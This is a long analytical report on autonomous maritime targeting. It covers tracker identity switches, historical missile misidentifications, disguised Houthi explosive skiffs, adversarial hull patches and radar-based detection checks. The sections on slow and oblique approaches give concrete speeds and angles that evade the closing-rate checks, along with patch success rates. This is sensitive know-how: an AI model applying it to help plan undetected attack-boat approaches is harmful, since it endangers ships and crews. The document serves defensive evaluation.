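The system usually keeps going. If an operator approves an attack on vessel A and the tracker then attaches A's track to vessel B, the craft follows B under the approval for A. Engineers call this tracking error an identity switch, and it can happen even when the detector makes no mistake. If A and B are both patrol boats, the label "patrol boat" is correct before and after the switch, the confidence score stays high, and the operator sees the same symbol moving across the chart.

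The operator approves an attack on a particular ship, but the software can attach that approval only to a track, say track 7, which is just a chain of linked boxes. If an identity switch moves the track to another vessel, the approval moves with it. Even a semi-autonomous weapon then attacks a vessel that nobody selected, although its orders and settings have not changed.

### How a tracker follows a vessel

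For each frame, a tracker first predicts where each vessel should appear. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of an object's position and speed, and of how far off that estimate may be. If the box around a boat was at pixel 100 and has been moving 4 pixels per frame, the filter predicts pixel 104.

The tracker then compares its predictions with the new detections and gives every possible pair a cost, which is low if the two fit well. MAir-SORT, the tracker that Zhao and colleagues built for their drone footage of the Yangtze, computes the cost as

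*C* = 0.55 (1 − IoU) + 0.30 *d*<sub>position</sub> + 0.15 *d*<sub>size</sub> + 0.20 *d*<sub>direction</sub> + 0.10 *d*<sub>angle</sub>

where IoU is the overlap between the predicted and the detected box, and each *d* is a scaled difference in position, size, direction of movement or the angle at which the vessel lies in the picture. The tracker rejects pairs that are too far apart or too different in size, then picks the cheapest one-to-one pairing, much as NavEYE does with radar and AIS.

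None of the five terms describes the vessel's colour or the shape of its superstructure, so MAir-SORT can barely distinguish two boats of the same size sailing close together on the same course. Other trackers, such as BoT-SORT, also compare appearance, which helps if the boats look different and cover enough pixels for the difference to show.

Once the tracker has matched a detection to a track, the filter corrects its estimate:

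new position = prediction + *K* × (detection − prediction)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the detection gets. If *K* is 0.5, the prediction is 104 and the detection is 108, the new position is 106, and the filter also raises its estimate of the boat's speed. But if the detection at 108 came from a different boat, the correction pulls the track towards that boat. The next prediction starts from there, which makes another wrong match more likely.

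When no detection fits, the tracker keeps predicting the vessel's position without corrections and marks the track as lost. MAir-SORT keeps a lost track for up to 40 frames, which is 40 seconds at the one frame per second that Zhao and colleagues sampled. During that time it accepts detections farther from the predicted position than it would for an active track. If one fits, the track resumes under its old number, which engineers call reacquisition. Keeping lost tracks stops a passing wave from ending them, but the wider limits also make the tracker more likely to match a track to the wrong vessel.

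### Crossings, turns and long gaps

When two boats approach each other in the picture, their bounding boxes may merge into one for a few frames. Once two boxes appear again, a tracker that relies on motion will match them as if each boat had continued in a straight line. This is correct if the boats passed each other, but if they turned back, the tracker swaps their labels because the boxes look nearly the same in both cases.

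Larger ships also hide smaller ones. A boat moving at 5 metres per second behind an anchored freighter 200 metres long disappears for 40 seconds, which is MAir-SORT's limit. If the boat stops behind the freighter and another comes out at the expected place and time, the system will probably assign the first boat's track to the second.

Turns can cause errors because the system predicts a vessel's position from its old course. If a boat travelling at 10 metres per second turns 90 degrees just as a wave hides it, ten seconds later it is about 140 metres from the predicted point. Another vessel closer to that point will match the prediction better.

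A drone's own movement shifts every tracked object in the picture at once, and a sharp turn can push the target out of view. MAir-SORT estimates the shift by following small patches of the picture from one frame to the next, then moves its predictions by the same amount. This probably works better on a river, where banks and bridges stay still, than on open sea, where most of the patches are moving water.

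The longer a vessel is out of view, the more candidates there are for its track. A vessel with top speed *v* that has been out of view for time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area

π(*vt*)²

After the system loses a boat capable of 10 metres per second, the boat could be anywhere in a circle that covers 0.5 square kilometres after 40 seconds and 113 square kilometres after ten minutes. If there is one other boat for every five square kilometres of sea, the circle contains on average 0.1 other boats after 40 seconds and about 23 after ten minutes. By then, motion is almost useless for telling the boats apart, and the software has to recognise the particular vessel. Published results on that task are few and uneven.

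Scott and Huang (2025), in *Maritime Vessel Tracking*, studied a related problem using AIS data from across US waters, with the vessel identifiers missing and only a fraction of the position reports remaining. Their software projects the end of each track forward and keeps a few physically plausible candidates for every new report. A neural network then picks one of them or starts a new track. On data not used in training, this approach was more accurate than methods that had not learned from labelled examples. A weapon also needs the option of starting a new track, because software that must always choose a candidate will choose one even when the target has gone.

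### How a near-perfect score can hide the wrong ship

Researchers often summarise a tracker's performance as multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

Over the whole video, FN is the number of missed vessel appearances, FP is the number of false boxes, IDSW is the number of times a vessel's track number changes, and GT is the number of true vessel appearances.

Another score, IDF1, measures how consistently each track stays with one vessel. The tester pairs every track with a single vessel for the whole video, choosing the pairing that gives the most agreement. The formula is

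IDF1 = 2 IDTP / (2 IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

where IDTP counts the boxes that lie on the vessel paired with their track, IDFP the boxes that lie on anything else, and IDFN the vessel appearances that the paired track did not cover.

If the software detects two vessels in every frame of a 1,000-frame video, with no false boxes, but swaps their labels halfway, each track follows the wrong ship for half the video. There are 2,000 vessel appearances and two changes of track number, so MOTA is 1 − 2/2,000, or 0.999, which is nearly perfect. Each track matches its paired vessel in only 500 frames, so IDTP, IDFP and IDFN are 1,000 each, and IDF1 is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5.

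IDF1 can also mislead because it doesn't show when the labels swapped. If they swap after frame 990 of a 1,000-frame video, IDF1 is 0.99, but the last ten frames may determine which ship a one-way attack craft hits. If they swap after frame 10, IDF1 is also 0.99, because the tester pairs each track with the vessel it followed for the other 990 frames. If an operator approved vessel A in the first ten frames, the weapon would then follow vessel B for the remaining 99 percent of the video. A navy would learn more from the share of approved targets that the track was still following at impact.

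### Identity errors on the Yangtze

Zhao and colleagues measured identity errors as well as detection. Their dataset contains 50 visible and infrared videos. People drew the boxes, numbered the vessels and matched them with AIS tracks by hand.

The researchers compared MAir-SORT with three established trackers on eight sequences, which included sun glare, haze, night and a bridge that blocked the view. All four trackers received the same detections, so the differences in the results come from the tracking.

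| Tracker | How it matches detections | Changes of track number | MOTA | IDF1 | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | Predicted motion and overlap of boxes | 56 | 82.0% | 79.2% | 0.2 ms |
| ByteTrack | Also uses detections with low confidence scores | 63 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 0.7 ms |
| BoT-SORT | Motion and appearance, corrected for camera movement | 12 | 82.0% | 89.5% | 10.8 ms |
| MAir-SORT | The five-part cost above, corrected for camera movement | 2 | 83.8% | 91.8% | 2.9 ms |

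SORT and BoT-SORT have the same MOTA, although SORT changed track numbers almost five times as often. The published recall and precision imply that the sequences contain about 11,700 vessel appearances, so SORT's 56 changes lowered its MOTA by only about half a percentage point. Missed vessels and false boxes account for nearly all the rest of its shortfall.

The count of identity changes combines two errors with very different consequences for a weapon. One is giving the same vessel a new number, as SORT and ByteTrack did in the scenes with the bridge, haze and darkness. If an approval applies only to the old number, it lapses, and the operator has to look again. The other error, the dangerous one, is giving an old number to a different vessel. Zhao and colleagues do not report the two errors separately, so their figures do not show how often any tracker followed the wrong ship.

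The researchers also counted how often the AIS name attached to a visual track changed from one evaluated period to the next. Simple distance comparisons produced 17 changes, or eight to nine after correction for the drone's movement. With the same correction, their own method averaged 2.33 changes over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.52. Because changes are counted in whole numbers, the three runs must have had 0, 2 and 5 changes. All three used the same design and training data, and the method's average precision stayed above 98 percent.

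Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that eight sequences are too few and call for tests with more varied traffic, drone movement and AIS coverage. Their tracker had 2 changes against BoT-SORT's 12, but that lead could shrink or grow in other waters.

### Two missiles that hit unintended ships

Anti-ship missiles have long selected their final target after launch. An Exocet, for example, flies most of the way towards a position set before launch, then switches on a radar in its nose to search for a ship. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocets at a British carrier group. The British ships fired chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that produce false radar echoes.

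In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1983), the defence minister Peter Blaker said that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship". They locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned merchant ship at the edge of their search area. She caught fire and later sank, and twelve men died.

Think Defence, a British blog, quotes the official Board of Inquiry's finding that two missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor. It also reprints a diary extract according to which the chaff worked for a second before the missiles locked on again. That is closer to an identity switch, in which the missiles lost one object and reacquired another. In Blaker's account, they found no warship and took another ship instead. His official answer is safer to rely on, but it supports only the weaker claim that the missiles locked on to a ship the pilots had probably not aimed at. Blaker had been asked about a rear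 admiral's reported remark that the missiles were aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes, but he would say only that the Argentines had fired at the group. The Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters and munitions for the British forces, so she had military value even if she was not the intended target.

In December 1988, a US Navy jet on exercise off Hawaii fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive charge at an old ship serving as a target. The missile hit a bystander, the Indian freighter Jag Vivek, and killed a crewman. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy stated that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path to home in on it "instead of the original target". The pilot had launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships. A shorter Los Angeles Times report, *Missile Kills Merchant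 Ship's Crewman*, also gives the Navy's explanation that the guidance system locked on to the freighter.

The Navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. The Navy said she had entered a closed area, for which it had issued a warning four days earlier. The captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and told him, 40 minutes before the impact, that he was clear of the danger area. The Navy was still investigating when the newspaper reported this. On either account, the shot was safe only if no other ship was where the missile could detect it, because nobody could change the missile's target after launch.

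### From radar seekers to cameras

The sequence of events in both cases can recur with a camera-guided craft. A person chooses a target or a group, the weapon travels out of that person's sight, and its sensor locks on to an object that fits its target criteria. Countermeasures such as smoke can also redirect the craft, because hiding a warship from the camera leaves the neighbouring ships as the best remaining matches, much as chaff left the Atlantic Conveyor.

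A radar seeker of the 1980s could use little more than the position and strength of an echo to tell a freighter from a warship. A camera in good light records shape and colour, so the software can compare the vessel ahead with a picture of the one the operator approved. It can also send the camera's image to the operator if the radio works.

However, fog, spray and low waves interrupt a camera more often than a radar, so a camera-guided craft may have to find its target again more often. It may also search for much longer, because a sea drone can patrol for hours, and many more vessels can enter its search area in that time. A Harpoon's full-length flight lasts under six minutes at the speed and range the Navy gave, 684 miles per hour and 65 miles. We therefore can't estimate from the two missile cases how often camera-guided craft will make this mistake.

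### Limits, aborts and fresh approval

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive already requires some protection. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, points out that the limit on area was new. The 2012 version required only a limit on time.

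Such limits on area and time reduce the number of vessels that a weapon can hit by mistake. A craft that may attack only within a two-kilometre square for the next ten minutes cannot chase a ferry down the coast. But if the system loses its target and starts tracking a fishing boat beside it, the craft can attack that boat without breaking either limit.

A stricter rule is to abort whenever the tracker loses the target. This works only if the software registers the loss. When two labels swap, both tracks stay active and nothing triggers the abort. The rule also has to cover doubtful matches, for instance when two boxes merge, or when the best pairing has a mismatch score of 0.40 and the next best 0.42. Aborting is also a problem for a craft full of explosives, which must then return, destroy itself or drift as a hazard to other ships.

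After losing its target, the craft may continue only with fresh approval, and only once the operator has confirmed that the reacquired vessel is the original one. The operator needs the pictures from before and after the gap, and the length of the gap, because grey patrol boats look alike and a current picture alone would not reveal a switch. Sending this takes a working radio link, which an opponent will try to jam. The 2012 directive's list of causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes degraded communications, jamming and decoys.

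When the link is jammed, the number of correct attacks these rules prevent depends on how often the software would have reacquired the right vessel. Suppose that 40 out of 100 attack craft lose their targets on the final approach, and that the software would reacquire the right vessel for 36 of them and a wrong one for 4. With a working link, operators could approve most of the 36 and reject most of the 4. Without a link, a navy that insists on fresh approval gives up 36 correct attacks to prevent 4 wrong ones. An opponent who knows the rule can defend a ship cheaply by hiding it with smoke and jamming the link.

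That gives navies a strong reason to let the software continue alone. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying only on AI. But letting the software reacquire a target unsupervised also carries a military risk, because an opponent can then use countermeasures to steer the weapon to another ship. That ship may still be a valid target in waters with only enemy warships, but probably not in a strait full of fishing boats, where the software would also choose wrongly more often because there are more boats it could mistake for the target.

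A navy could reduce the need for fresh approval by authorising the craft in advance to continue after very short tracking gaps. Suppose that no vessel in the area can exceed 10 metres per second, and that every other vessel was more than 100 metres from the target when the camera lost it. Each vessel can move at most 50 metres in five seconds, so one that reappears within that time and within 50 metres of the target's last position must be the target. After a longer gap, or in closer traffic, the craft would need fresh approval or have to abort. This rule depends on the detector having found every boat nearby, because the craft could still follow a small boat that the detector missed.

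## Can a disguised vessel deceive image recognition, and can a second sensor reveal it?

A disguised vessel can deceive image recognition, because the software judges a boat by its appearance, which the owner controls. A second sensor can reveal some disguises, since a boat carrying explosives still has to reach its target and radar measures how it moves. Reifschneider, of Duke University, studied both problems for a port guarded by cameras on shore. In simulated attacks, a check on how fast a boat approached its target flagged 94 to 95 percent of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots. It missed most boats that came in slowly or at a wide angle.

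### Printed patterns on the hull

The study assumes an attacker who wants to steer an explosive USV into a berth or an anchored ship. The attacker can change the boat's appearance and choose its speed and route, but can't falsify the radar's measurements. The camera software may miss the boat or mislabel it as a fishing, sailing or recreational vessel.

If a port also has radar, a disguised boat that the camera labels as harmless is a bigger problem than one that the camera fails to detect. A simple presence check raises an alarm whenever the radar tracks an object that the camera has not detected, so it reveals the undetected boat. It raises no alarm for the mislabelled boat, because both sensors detect a vessel in the same place.

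Reifschneider tested how easily an attacker could cause either failure. He assembled 25,262 images with 71,501 labelled vessels, mostly from four public collections, and trained three detectors, two from one family and one of a different design. Although only about one image in a hundred showed a USV, the detectors recognised most undisguised USVs, so he was testing the attacks on detectors that worked.

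An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a neural network misread an image. In earlier research on road traffic, stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Reifschneider digitally placed patches on boats' hulls and counted the boats that a detector had found without the patches but missed with them. He left out boats that bad viewing conditions alone would have hidden.

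An attacker with full knowledge of the detector hid 18 to 23 percent of the boats. An attacker who knew only the detector's model family hid 18 to 29 percent, and patches developed on one design hid 5 to 8 percent from the other. Each percentage comes from 33 to 37 images, so 29 percent is about ten boats, and a gap of a few points between two detectors is not meaningful. Severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

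In 420 attempts, no patch made a detector label a USV as harmless. The attempts reused the same few dozen images, however, and counting about 35 images once each puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If all 420 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.7 percent. The study tested only one kind of patch. In an earlier experiment that Reifschneider cites, patches on cars made a detector report a bus in over 90 percent of trials. He suggests that smaller targets and fewer training pictures may explain the difference, but he did not test this.

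### Fishing boats that carry explosives

An attacker can physically disguise a vessel without knowing anything about the recognition software. If the attacker converts a real fishing boat, the detector may correctly label it "fishing boat". The error is assuming that a fishing boat is harmless. A more accurate detector would only report the same label with a higher score.

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used such boats since at least 2020. Covert Shores' *Houthi's Blowfish*, an online guide to the group's sea drones, describes a failed attack in March 2020 in which four uncrewed fishing skiffs tried to reach an oil tanker off Yemen's southern coast. Such skiffs are good camouflage because crews in the region meet them constantly. Binnie's *Saudi military reveals unmanned boat attacked tanker in Gulf of Aden* describes a picture in which an armed guard appears to point a rifle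 at the first of two approaching skiffs.

On 12 June 2024, a white craft five to seven metres long hit the bulk carrier Tutor in the stern and flooded her engine room, according to Janes. Cardash reports in *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* that two mannequins were sitting in the craft. One sailor died, the crew abandoned the ship, and she sank after further hits. Fenix Insight's *Houthi Skiff-type one-way attack uncrewed surface vessel* (2025) finds this skiff nearly identical to those of 2020 and infers a common design that the Houthis will probably use again.

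Cardash recounts that fishermen found another boat, which had never reached a target, drifting near the strait of Bab al-Mandab. They dragged the blue wooden boat ashore and left it among their own for a month before villagers noticed wires coming out of a hole in the hull. Bomb disposal technicians found 25 kilograms of C-4 and at least 50 kilograms of TNT under the deck. Perhaps nobody had looked closely during that month. But if local fishermen did not recognise the boat as a weapon when it lay among their own, a camera several kilometres away would have little chance of doing so.

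Cardash thinks the mannequins are there to make defenders hesitate until the boat is too close to stop. Marine Link's *Houthi Explosive Drone Boat Attacks Escalate Red Sea Danger* (2024) quotes a maritime security official who believed that some dummies resembled pirates, which would alarm a crew rather than reassure it. Even a real person aboard doesn't rule out a drone attack because, according to Covert Shores, a pilot steers Houthi craft to the start of the attack and then moves to another vessel.

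The Red Sea cases involved human lookouts on merchant ships. Tollast (2024), in *Houthi drone boat attack shows growing use of tactic*, notes that these ships lack warships' long-range optics and reports a British warning to crews that sea drones can look like crewed motor boats from a distance. The disguises have deceived people, but these cases don't show how often they would deceive software.

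Other attackers may have used false official markings. The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attacks on Three Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tankers in the Black Sea* (2026) relays unconfirmed reports that the sea drones sent against two anchored tankers that May were marked "police".

### Comparing a boat's class with its movement

Reifschneider's second check tests whether the movement tracked by radar is normal for the class of vessel the camera identified. He adapted the idea from PercepGuard, a system for self-driving cars that uses the same camera to classify an object and measure its movement. An attack on that camera can therefore corrupt both the class and the measured movement, whereas radar gives the port a separate measurement of movement.

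The check uses the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how fast the distance to the protected berth shrinks:

closing rate = *v* cos *θ*

where *v* is the speed and *θ* the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the berth. A boat that heads straight for the berth at 20 knots has a closing rate of 20 knots. If it steers 60 degrees to one side, the rate drops to 10 knots.

Reifschneider took a week of AIS tracks from the US coast in June 2023 and set cutoffs that about 5 percent of harmless approaches would exceed. Some classes had too few approaches for a cutoff of their own, so they share the pooled values of 25.5 knots for speed and 14.1 for closing rate.

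| Class assigned by the camera | Speed cutoff | Closing-rate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 21.9 knots | 10.9 knots |
| Sailing | 25.5 knots (pooled) | 7.6 knots |
| Fishing | 25.5 knots (pooled) | 14.1 knots (pooled) |
| Passenger ferry | 29.8 knots | 28.0 knots |

The software calculates speed and closing rate over several minutes of track. It checks speed within twelve nautical miles (22 kilometres) of the berth, but uses the closing rate only within six (11 kilometres).

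No recorded tracks of USV attacks are public, so Reifschneider had to construct them. Each simulated attack follows a harmless vessel's recorded approach up to a chosen distance from the berth, then heads for the berth at constant speed on an artificial track. The simulation assumes that the camera has already labelled the boat as harmless, usually as "recreational", the label that best suits a fast boat. Recent attacks give that choice some support. The Straits Times' *Sea drones target oil tankers in the Middle East* describes footage of a small, speedboat-shaped object racing into the side of the tanker Sonangol Namibe, which a sea drone apparently hit near an Iraqi port in March 2026.

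For direct runs that began within four nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94 percent of boats at 15 knots and 95 percent at 20 knots. The speed check flagged about 12 percent, and most of those would have triggered it anyway through their recorded, harmless movement. Pleasure boats often travel at 20 knots but seldom head straight for a berth at that speed. At 30 knots the speed check flagged 96 percent and the closing-rate check 99 percent. The best of several statistical models that weighed many features of the track flagged only about 80 percent of the 15- and 20-knot runs.

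The camera contributes less to these results than the design suggests. When Reifschneider gave every class the same closing-rate cutoff, detection of the boats labelled recreational fell only from 94 to 91 percent at 15 knots and from 95 to 90 percent at 20 knots. Detection therefore depends mostly on the radar and a known berth position. The class label is more useful for ferries, which head quickly for a berth every day. With the shared cutoff, the check flagged 12 of 151 harmless ferry approaches.

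If an alarm sounds whenever either check flags a boat, 4.9 percent of all harmless approaches set it off, and 12.3 percent of harmless recreational approaches do. A port with 200 recreational arrivals on a summer day would get about 25 alarms, nearly all of them false because hostile boats are rare. False alarms are even more common for boats that come close. The closing-rate check flagged 31 percent of the harmless vessels whose tracks Reifschneider used to build the attacks, which had approached the berths more closely than most.

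### Slow and oblique approaches

An attacker who keeps below both cutoffs can escape the checks. For example, a boat labelled recreational that travels at 10 knots on a straight course stays under the closing-rate cutoff of 10.9. The check flagged 27 percent of such runs, but Reifschneider counts those flags as false alarms because they disappear when the calculation covers only the simulated part of the track.

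A faster boat can lower its closing rate by steering at an angle to the berth and spiralling inwards. The results below cover boats labelled recreational that began their run within four nautical miles. The warning is the time left when either check first flags the boat, and a missed boat counts as zero.

| Approach | Flagged by speed check | Flagged by closing-rate check | Median warning | Median length of run |
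|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 knots, 45 degrees off | 12% | 90% | 5.3 min | 7.1 min |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off | 11% | 27% | none | 10.1 min |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off, then a turn to the berth at 1 nautical mile | 12% | 93% | 0.5 min | 8.0 min |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off | 99% | 27% | 8.2 min | 9.9 min |

A boat travelling at 30 knots, 70 degrees off a direct approach, closes at only about 10 knots, but its speed reveals it. At 20 knots and 60 degrees, it passes both checks most of the time. When the boat turns late, it is detected 93 percent of the time, but half a minute of warning is too short for a patrol boat to do anything useful. Even on direct runs, boats that began their attack within one nautical mile left no warning time.

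Escaping the checks costs the attacker time. A boat that keeps its closing rate at or below 10.9 knots needs at least

(*R* − 0.3) / 10.9 hours

to travel from *R* nautical miles to the end of the simulated run, 0.3 nautical miles from the berth. From six nautical miles, that is about 31 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for a direct run at 30 knots. The extra 20 minutes help only if the defenders use them to take a closer look, and nothing in the motion data would prompt them to do so.

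### From the simulation to a real port

Reifschneider assumed that the disguise had worked and tested what radar could do afterwards. He never showed the detectors a disguised boat, and he could not have tested the speedboat disguise properly because his shore images had no vessels labelled as recreational speedboats. All the patch tests were digital, so real paint on a wet, moving hull may produce different results.

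Using AIS tracks in place of radar probably made the task easier. AIS positions come with a vessel's identity, while a radar can lose a boat, report false echoes or assign one boat's track to another nearby. The week of data also excludes small craft that don't broadcast AIS. Tollast notes that boats lying low in choppy water are hard to detect on radar. Without a radar track, neither the presence check nor the motion check can work.

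Evidence is most limited for fishing boats, the disguise that the Houthis have used. Only eight simulated attacks labelled "fishing" began within four nautical miles at a typical top speed for the class, and they came from three recorded voyages. The closing-rate check flagged seven of the eight at 15.6 knots. But the fishing cutoff is 14.1 knots, so a converted skiff could head straight for a berth at 13 knots without exceeding it. On the 20-knot, 60-degree course, the check flagged none of the eight.

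The cameras and the protected positions were also fixed, whereas the Tutor was under way. A freighter doing 12 knots closes on a drifting pleasure boat dead ahead at 12 knots, which is already over the recreational cutoff. On a ship or a patrolling USV, the checks would have to account for the vessel's own movement, and the cutoffs would have to be recalibrated. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which contacts operators should examine first and advises against using them for autonomous interception.

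### Repainted warships in the Black Sea

Russia has used disguise to protect ships from attacking drones. In June 2023, observers noticed that a Russian frigate's bow and stern had changed from grey to nearly black. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* interpreted this as an attempt to confuse Ukrainian drone operators and questioned its effectiveness. At least three more warships soon had similar paint, and all four could carry Kalibr cruise missiles, according to Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships*.

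The paint makes a ship look shorter. If it hides 15 metres at each end of a 90-metre ship, the visible part is 60 metres long and may resemble a smaller, less valuable class. Length is one of the few features still visible when a distant ship covers only a handful of pixels, so the paint could mislead software as well as people.

British intelligence thought in March 2024 that the paint probably made the ships a less appealing target. It said the Russians had also painted ship silhouettes on the sides of quays, probably to confuse drone operators (Euromaidan Press, 2024). Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024) quotes the British conclusion that such measures were unlikely to reduce losses significantly.

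A nearby merchant ship filmed that month's attack on the patrol ship Sergei Kotov with an ordinary camera, while the Ukrainian sea drones filmed their approach in infrared. According to Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared*, the patrol ship's black bow and stern stand out in the ordinary footage, but the paint is not noticeable in the infrared. This suggests that a thermal camera can defeat a disguise that consists only of dark paint, although the footage covers one ship on one night and doesn't show how recognition software would have labelled the ship.

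Infrared helps less against a converted skiff, which has the hull and probably the engine of a fishing boat. A mannequin might look wrong without body heat, but the sun could warm it enough to pass for a person at a distance.

### Suspicion of real fishing boats

Crews who know about disguised boats have reason to distrust every fishing boat that comes near. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2025), which sends security notices to merchant ships, reported that a merchant ship's guards exchanged fire with a small craft 15 nautical miles west of Yemen in December 2025. The exchange appeared to be a misunderstanding with local fishermen, and JMIC told lookouts to take care to distinguish legitimate fishing from piracy.

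In July 2026, a tanker's guards fired warning shots at skiffs south of Aden after one came very close, and the boats turned away. Marine Link's *Tanker Approached by Multiple Small Boats Off Yemen* (2026) does not establish what the skiffs were doing. Guards can fire warning shots while still unsure of a boat's purpose, but a strike by a one-way attack craft leaves no room for that doubt.

The two sides may disagree about what kind of boat was hit even after a strike. In September 2026, the US military said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to seize one of its uncrewed vessels. Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats, with several fishermen missing. Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) gives both accounts but does not establish which is right. In another case, Iran's army said that a US drone had struck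 a fishing boat with three people aboard and that the boat's owner was missing. UA.News' *Iran says US drone hit fishing boat* gives only the Iranian account. Neither article links the strikes to image recognition.

A real fishing boat may also help an attacker without carrying a weapon. An analysis from the Lowy Institute suggests that an Iranian ship suspected of gathering intelligence for Houthi attacks could have used local fishing boats as lookouts. Defenders who treat every local fishing boat as suspect would endanger many people who have nothing to do with the attacks and whose boats may have special legal protection.

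Training the software on pictures of disguised boats would not remove the problem. Suppose explosive and ordinary skiffs look identical to the camera, and one skiff in 1,000 is explosive. The most accurate score for "hostile" would then be 0.001 for every skiff. But engineers often add extra examples of a rare class so that the network learns to recognise it. If they train it on equal numbers of both kinds, it will tend to give every skiff a score of about 0.5. The score would be higher because of the mix of training pictures, without any new information about a particular boat.

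Telling the boats apart requires information from another source. JMIC (2024) advises crews to look at what is inside a skiff and note which other vessels are nearby, but not to approach or board an uncrewed skiff. A small aerial drone could view the inside of a skiff from above without putting anyone at risk, and might show that its crew are mannequins. It would not have found the explosives in the boat at Bab al-Mandab, because they were under the deck.

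## What do sea trials and combat show, and how much testing would be enough?

Public accounts of sea trials and combat show that uncrewed boats can reach and damage a target, but they contain almost no evidence on whether recognition software picks the right vessel. The boats hit fixed or drifting objects that could be found without such software, and the published accounts of the few recognition trials give no error counts. To be 95 percent confident that a system errs in at most 1 percent of encounters, a navy would need about 300 independent trials without a mistake.

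### Accidents in the 2025 boat trials

In July 2025, the US Navy tested autonomous boats from competing companies off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its starboard side, jumped across its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the two boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. In a separate test weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention. Reuters reported both accidents in an August article carried by The Japan Times (2025) and TRT World.

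An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. Neither the Pentagon nor the unit explained the pause, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, so the pause does not show that its software caused the collision.

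These trials tested navigation and control. It is unclear from the Reuters account whether the moving boat failed to detect the stationary one it hit, or detected it but never received or carried out the order to avoid it. The accidents still matter for targeting, because any rule requiring an attack craft to abort after losing its target assumes that the craft will carry out the abort command. A boat that accelerates when it should be under tow might fail to carry out that command.

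The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported on setbacks at Anduril, whose Lattice software was running a group of Navy boats in May 2025. According to a summary in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews were towing them ashore until nine the next morning. Four sailors added unusually critical comments to a routine follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Law in Action is a blog openly hostile to Anduril, so its details deserve less weight than the Reuters account. If the details are right, this was another failure of control. Idling is safer than accelerating, but a boat full of explosives drifting through traffic is still dangerous.

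Larger vessels have also needed people to step in. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety crews aboard the Navy's Overlord prototypes disabled the vessels 13 times during tests in the Pacific. Whether that is a high failure rate depends on how many hours or miles the vessels sailed on their own.

The Navy has since decided that the vessels are ready for production. Gassler, a Navy official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that industry investment and technological maturity were sufficient to buy medium USVs through a competitive marketplace without more government-funded prototypes. That judgement covers the vehicles, whose hulls and autopilots can be mature while the software that labels other ships is still untested.

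### Trials that involved recognition

In November 2024, the Naval Postgraduate School ran a trial much closer to the targeting problem. Two USVs moved in formation, searched for intruding boats with low-light cameras, and identified them as friend, foe or neutral. A crewed boat with a researcher aboard followed the USVs. The Navy's public account, a photo caption in *Long-Standing Navy Program Accelerates Drone, AI, and Technology Development Under Field Conditions* (Langholf, 2025), gives no results or number of encounters.

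The caption also doesn't explain how the boats told friend from foe. An image alone doesn't show whose side a boat is on, so the organisers may have assigned a type of boat to each side, or the friendly boats may have reported their positions by radio. According to the caption, the data will help evaluate and expand a neural network "that improves detection", which is an easier task than identification. The trial took place at Camp Roberts, an inland military base, so the boats presumably ran on a lake with little of the swell and clutter of the open sea.

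A useful trial report would give a separate count for each combination of a vessel's true side and the label the software gave it. Suppose the drone boats meet 20 friends, 20 foes and 20 neutrals, and the software labels 57 of the 60 correctly. Its accuracy is 95 percent whichever three it got wrong, but foes labelled neutral would get past the patrol, and neutrals labelled foe could be attacked.

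The 2025 demonstration for the Joint Staff also involved recognition. According to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*, MARTAC provided the boats and Turbine-One provided the recognition software. The article credits them with "real-world capability that is tactically relevant", but it adds no evidence on errors to AFCEA's account.

### Bandar Abbas and the hulk in the Pacific

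On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs carrying explosives hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, in the first American use of sea drones in combat. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the strike the next day and said the target was a submarine and ship maintenance facility. Its video shows a boat attacking a pier with a gantry on rails that appeared to hold a miniature submarine. The video ends without an assessment of the damage, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026).

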